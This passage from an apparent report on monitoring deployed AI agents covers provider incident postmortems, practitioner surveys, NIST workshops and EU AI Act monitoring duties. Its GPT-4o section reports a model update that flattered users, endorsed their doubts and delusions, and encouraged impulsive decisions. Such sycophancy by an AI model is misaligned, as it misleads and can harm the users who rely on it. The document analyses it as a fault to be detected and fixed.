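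Users in the Hacker News thread disagreed about the remedy. The user who wrote the analysis said that reasoning stayed shallow at maximum effort with the February feature switched off. Another user reported that the same two settings restored the earlier quality. Rerunning saved February tasks under both the old and new settings could have tested this, but neither user had done so.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

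On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even users' delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

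OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the problem to the combined effect of several training changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, testing each change separately could not have revealed the problem.

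The release had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The trial was a properly controlled comparison of the old and new models, but its result was misleading because it counted users' approval as success, and people often reward agreement.

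OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. An operator that relied on ratings to monitor its agent could therefore have received a more sycophantic model and recorded an improvement.

### The Codex investigation

In the autumn of 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an unusually open-ended search for the cause. OpenAI moved its staff to the setup that customers used, removed more than 60 internal feature switches and assigned a team to test one hypothesis after another. A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had served it.

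The team also trained models that used details such as the program's version, the time of day and the type of server to predict whether users would keep using Codex. These models and direct tests pointed to slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed. Another fault, in the code that forces output into a required structure, made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

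The team compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the tool definitions, which they concluded did no harm. An operator could not have made this comparison from outside.

Some of the causes were changes in how people used Codex. A growing share of sessions were long enough for Codex to compact the history, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. Users had also connected more MCP tools over time. OpenAI recommends simpler setups based on its tests but doesn't estimate how much the extra tools contributed. Tibo found no single large fault and attributes the complaints to a combination of changing use and small problems.

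The search missed at least one fault, on the tool side. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch dates it to a release on October 1, 2025, which added a security step that ran before the main program. Programs started by the agent then received different environment variables (settings such as where to find software libraries) from those in the user's shell. According to Fitch, the affected programs switched to a fallback without displaying an obvious error, and this happened only in public releases on machines with certain settings.

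OpenAI had tested every version of the program from 0.40 onward and found equal performance. The tests must have included the faulty version, 0.43, but a standard test machine may well have lacked the settings that triggered the problem. Fitch reported the cause and a way to reproduce the problem on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day. Users could have caught the problem with a test call that had the agent list its environment variables and compared them with the shell's.

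### The incidents compared

Repair times in the table run from the first release of a fault to the first fix. The last column is based on the methods described earlier.

| Incident | Cause | Traffic affected | Time to repair | Who noticed | Monitor that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing | Wrong servers | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days | Users | Same tasks on two cloud platforms, in many separate sessions |
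| Claude, stray characters | Wrong server setting | Some requests to three models | 8 days | Users, then Anthropic | Search for unexpected scripts in replies |
| Claude, lost tokens | Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | 10 to 18 days | Anthropic, then users | Prompts with near-certain answers, at busy and quiet times |
| Claude Code, effort | New default | Users who kept the default | 34 days | Users | Effort setting recorded in each trace |
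| Claude Code, history | Repeated deletion | Sessions resumed after an hour | 15 days | Users | Test tasks with an hour's pause |
| Claude Code, length limit | System prompt | Claude Code on three models | 4 days | Anthropic, after complaints | Large paired test of each prompt change |
| GPT-4o | Combined training changes | ChatGPT users on the default model | 5 days | Users, and some testers beforehand | Test battery for sycophancy |
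| Codex, mixed languages | Output-format bug | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published | Users | Search for unexpected scripts in replies |
| Codex, environment | Security step | Some machines | 100 days | One user | Test call that lists environment variables |

Faults lasted longest when they affected few people or had no distinctive symptom. The Codex environment fault produced no error and affected only some machines. By contrast, GPT-4o changed in the same way for everyone at about the same time, in a product that had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anthropic removed the length limit quickly, mainly because it was already investigating when it introduced the limit.

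An operator who sent probes directly to the model would have missed the three Claude Code changes, but seeing no change in the results would have given them reason to look at the harness, the tools or the requests.

### Do providers degrade models on purpose?

Many users suspect that providers quietly weaken their models to save computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, collects the circumstantial evidence from that spring. Demand for Claude had grown very fast, the service had suffered outages, and Anthropic had tightened usage limits at peak hours and said its infrastructure was "stretched". Users also resented the company's first replies, which implied that nothing was wrong.

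Anthropic has denied the charge each time, stating in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Willison points out that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, though Willison (2026) accepted that those about Claude Code had real causes in the harness.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as degrading a model. Anthropic deliberately made medium effort the default because it was faster and used fewer tokens, though it knew from its own tests that the results were slightly worse. The change was public and easy to reverse, and it did not alter the model's weights, so it does not support the charge that Anthropic secretly weakened the model.

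Anthropic's motive for deleting old reasoning is harder to judge. The company said it wanted to make resumed sessions faster and cheaper for users, and the change would presumably have saved it money too. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs and was using "latency" as an excuse. The bug is poor evidence for that, since it made the cache useless and requests more expensive to process.

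The session logs provide no good evidence for users' suspicion that Claude reasons less when servers are busy. Between March 8 and April 1, estimated reasoning was longer in US working hours (589 characters) than in the evening and at night (485). Even so, benvanik concludes that reasoning depended on load, because the ratio between the best and worst hours had grown from 2.6 to 8.8. But the best hour had only 13 blocks of reasoning and the second best had 50, and without those two hours the ratio is 2.6 again.

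Other measurements are difficult to interpret. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives neither the tasks nor the dates. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures barely differ, and they compare two models, so they are not evidence that either model got worse after release. Some people in the Hacker News thread noticed a decline when using other harnesses, which Anthropic's explanation does not cover, while others noticed none. A public performance tracker also showed nothing unusual.

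Providers sometimes substitute a weaker model by design. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, cites OpenAI's help pages as stating that some ChatGPT subscribers move to a "mini" model after 160 GPT-5.5 messages in three hours. Vaughan found no notice of the switch in the program and warns that it can affect Codex sessions that use a ChatGPT login. OpenAI publishes the quota, but a user who hasn't read about it will experience the switch as an unexplained decline.

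A better way to test the suspicion would be to run the same tasks with the same settings at busy and quiet hours, in random order, for several weeks. A consistent difference would show that quality depends on load. It would not show that the provider lowered quality on purpose, because quality can also drop by accident. Anthropic's routing error, for example, grew worse after an ordinary load-balancing change.

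### Which incidents become public

A fault appears in a postmortem only if somebody finds it and the company decides to write about it. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Both of its postmortems and OpenAI's two reports followed loud public complaints about products with very many users. The refund agent's operator doesn't have that many users, so a fault that affected only its customers might never come to a provider's attention. The endpoint audits described earlier avoid this problem because they run on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained.

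Providers supply most of the facts about their own failures. Outsiders can't verify that 16% of requests were misrouted in the worst hour, or why Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning. Detailed technical accounts deserve some trust, particularly when they include embarrassing facts such as OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers. Users' reports are an independent check, but users have interests too. Laurenzo's team wanted more reasoning for its subscription fee, and its analysis ends by asking for it.

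Finding a fault during an investigation does not prove that it caused the complaints. Large systems probably contain small bugs at all times, and engineers who search hard for a week will find some. Tibo presents the Codex bugs as a partial explanation at most. Anthropic's explanation is stronger for the stray characters, which match the fault it found, than for Sonnet 4, where it never reproduced the compiler bug. Complaints can also continue after a repair. Nolan quotes a user who still found Claude Code "barely usable" in the days after the last fix.

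Published cases probably understate how often changes in tools and requests cause an agent's performance to decline. A model provider has many customers who can compare their experiences, while a warehouse that changes a date format may break only one shop's agent. When customers start asking for harder things, nobody is at fault, so nobody writes a postmortem. Suppose that in one year 100 declines began with models and 100 with tools, and that 50 of the model cases but only 5 of the tool cases became public. Models would then account for 50 of the 55 published cases, or 91%.

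## Surveys of practice and official guidance

Postmortems cover serious incidents at a few large companies. To learn what other operators do, researchers have surveyed and interviewed people who run AI systems, and a US government agency has held workshops with them.

### The NIST workshops

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the broadest official account. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) combined three workshops with a review of 87 papers. They drafted a set of categories from 23 of the papers, with suggestions from three language models, and revised it after the workshops. The workshops took place online in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 invited outsiders and 157 people at a larger meeting. These figures add up to 216, although the appendix gives the total as over 250. At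 the larger meeting, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and 42 as deployers or distributors, and some chose more than one role. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, chat logs and shared documents.

The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure provides consistent service
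- human factors: whether its outputs are good and people can understand it
- security: whether it resists attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and internal rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

These categories group monitoring by its purpose, not by what has changed. If the warehouse renames an argument and refunds start to fail, the failures belong under functionality and the server errors under operations, but no category specifically covers tools. If a company assigned each category to a different team, there might still be nobody comparing tool definitions.

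Rao and colleagues mark attendees' remarks in italics, which makes it possible to compare them with the authors' own conclusions:

| Topic | What attendees said | What the authors conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | They asked how to detect a "stale" model, and how quick interventions affect drift monitoring | Detecting drift and declining performance is a barrier to monitoring |
| Ground truth | They lack good datasets of correct answers | Evaluators often have no reliable reference for judging an output |
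| Logs | Logging is difficult in distributed infrastructure | Logs are hard to collect and combine when components are separate |
| Information | They can't see what outside applications do with their data, and much relevant information is proprietary | Information sharing is immature, and organisations may have little incentive to improve it |

The evidence on drift is limited to the attendees' two questions and a paper by Dolin and colleagues about detecting shifts in data. A "stale" model is usually one that has stayed the same while the world changed, so these remarks are mostly about changes in user requests, with little about updated models or tools.

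The literature is closer to attendees' views on ground truth. Dolin and colleagues write that correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable.

On logs, Rao and colleagues cite Biswas, who points out that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. The shop has a simpler version of this problem, because its model provider, warehouse and payment supplier each keep their own logs. It could attach one identifier to every call in a run, but the other companies would still have to store that identifier and share their records.

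Model developers also lack information, because they don't know how customers use a model unless deployers tell them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Pratt and Tanjaya that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Attendees, meanwhile, had trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and checking new features before using them. In the endpoint audits described earlier, two providers told Chauvin and colleagues that they could not share details of model changes, which is more direct evidence that providers withhold this information.

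Rao and colleagues count quotations by category but don't report how many attendees held each view, so a listed barrier may rest on a single remark. Their literature search ended in June 2025, before most of the experiments on agents and changing tools. The report is useful as a list of problems that practitioners and researchers recognise, but it doesn't rank them or test any solutions.

### Testing after release

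Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied teams whose agents had real users. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or pilot use.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (curated tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring. An A/B test can't reveal an unannounced model update that reaches both groups, and user feedback also changes when customers bring different requests. Most of these teams would therefore have struggled to distinguish a model change from a request shift. Some hadn't built a benchmark because they worked in regulated fields with no public data, where collecting and labelling examples took months. Others had clients who each needed a different set.

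*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom said they monitored systems in production. Of all respondents, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most production models had no monitoring. The two results can both be right, because a practitioner who monitors only one model out of five still counts towards the 77%.

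Teams that do run regression tests may not trust the results. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, 15 of them at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One got different scores from two runs of the same model and harness, and could not tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the harness. The same person said that running the tests after every code change would cost too much. The null tests and sample-size calculations described earlier help distinguish chance from a real flaw, but they require more runs and so increase the cost.

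Some teams check results in production instead. At one company, a data-science team ran evaluations after every deployment. Another company, in a regulated industry, paired each agent with a second agent that tracked adoption, defects prevented and business impact. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 70.5% rated using production outcomes as effective. That figure measures builders' opinions, and the study did not test whether these teams detected declines sooner.

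### Reliance on human review

Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods in Pan and colleagues' survey. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used a judge model and 42% used fixed rules. According to the paper's abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so this figure may include people who relied mainly on another method. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human review could be from about 57% to 86%.

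Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review some of the outputs. Typically, experts checked the answers in which the judge had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is especially useful for detecting drift, because without it the experts would not see mistakes that the judge made with high confidence.

Human review can also weaken over time. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of software practitioners checked the result after the agent finished, and 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step. But 42.1% sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information, and 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined.

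Suppose the shop's staff check all 1,000 refunds in April and find 100 errors, then check a random 600 of 1,000 in July and find 60. Reported errors have fallen by 40%, but the agent still makes a mistake in 10% of the refunds they check. The shop should therefore record how many refunds staff reviewed as well as how many errors they found. It should also choose the sample at random, because skipping the cases that look easy will change the share of errors among reviewed refunds.

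### Models, requests and tools

Teams know that model updates can break an agent. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything": a provider's update can alter an agent's planning and tool use even when the team hasn't edited any code, prompts or tools. One interviewee said that harness rules written to compensate for a weaker model later held back a stronger one. Another described repeatedly switching models because a better one had come out, but this was the team's own decision rather than drift. One team in Pan and colleagues' study kept older models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its workflows.

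Teams that know about the problem don't necessarily monitor for it. Only one respondent to the survey by Naveed and colleagues named tracking model versions and updates as a priority. That respondent had to write it in, though, and more people would probably have chosen it if it had been on the list of answers.

Practitioners in the same survey reported watching for shifts in input data, typically by comparing distributions, and tracking response times and error rates. Operators can't detect a change in a tool's default from error rates. None of Pan and colleagues' 13 main findings concerns changes in tools, and Naveed and colleagues asked about machine-learning systems in general, many of which call no tools. These surveys therefore can't show what share of agent operators compare tool definitions or make test calls.

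In the focus groups for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), researchers asked practitioners separately what information they captured systematically and what they used without capturing it. A future survey could be more precise by asking both questions about tools, which would distinguish teams that store every tool definition from those that check the supplier's website after something breaks.

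### Why surveys can't measure how often drift occurs

In a survey by Naveed and colleagues, 70% of practitioners said they had experienced problems in production. The figure was about 75% among those who monitored their systems and about 48% among those who did not. Monitoring is unlikely to cause problems. People who monitor may notice more of them, or people who have had problems may start to monitor. In either case, the share of people who report problems depends on how closely they look, so it can't be used as a failure rate.

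The reported repair times have a similar limitation. About 39% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took three days or more, but this figure can't include problems that nobody found. For example, such a survey would have missed Anthropic's routing error during the weeks before anyone recognised it.

These studies also reached different groups. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and describe their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Of the 80 respondents to Lyu and colleagues' survey, 55 came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Averaging percentages across the studies would be misleading, because someone building a coding agent at a large technology company may have little in common with someone running a shop's refund agent.

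### The EU's monitoring duty

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after release only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Chapter IX*, providers of these systems must have a written monitoring plan, and must collect and review experience from use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The Act defines a system's provider as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an agent on a rented model may therefore have to monitor the agent without being able to inspect the model.

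The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk. The job-interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied probably would be if it operated in the EU, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. *Article 72* also requires monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could cover an agent that passes work to another agent, but not an agent's use of an ordinary order database, which is not an AI system.

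The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, made the monitoring duty less specific and delayed related rules. The European Commission was due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but now has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. According to the preamble, this gives providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. In the meantime, they have no official template showing whether a plan should cover model versions, tool definitions or the mix of requests.

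Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the monitoring duty for AI in regulated products as applicable from August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify those systems as high-risk, and the requirements they must meet, don't apply until August 2, 2028. For listed uses such as recruitment, they apply from December 2, 2027. The monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates. According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

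Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An older agent may lose its exemption if a new model behind an unchanged name counts as a significant change in design.

### Who has to disclose changes

Two articles of the AI Act come close to requiring disclosure. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date and make it available to firms that build on the models. This should help an operator learn about a new model version. But the article sets no notice period for updates, and a company might not need to change its documentation after a serving fault like Anthropic's in 2025.

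Article 25 also covers tools. A company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider could use this agreement to require notice of a changed default or a renamed argument. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty subject to fines. However, the article doesn't expressly require notice of every change, it exempts free and open-source tools, and it takes effect only with the other postponed rules.

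Article 25 doesn't help the refund agent's operator, whose system is probably not high-risk. The shop would have to negotiate notice of tool changes in its contracts with the warehouse and the payment supplier. In the United States, Rao and colleagues cite a White House memo with continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies, but their report imposes no duties on companies. Providers' promises after an incident, such as Anthropic's promise to run quality evaluations continuously, are voluntary.

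Even when providers disclose a change, operators may not act on it in time. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that used models their providers later withdrew. Four in five genuine migrations to another model happened after the old one had stopped responding, and this share was higher when the provider had given less notice. These projects may have fewer maintainers than commercial products, but the pattern suggests that longer notice would help. The failures were often easy to miss, so operators also need an alert for when a model stops responding.
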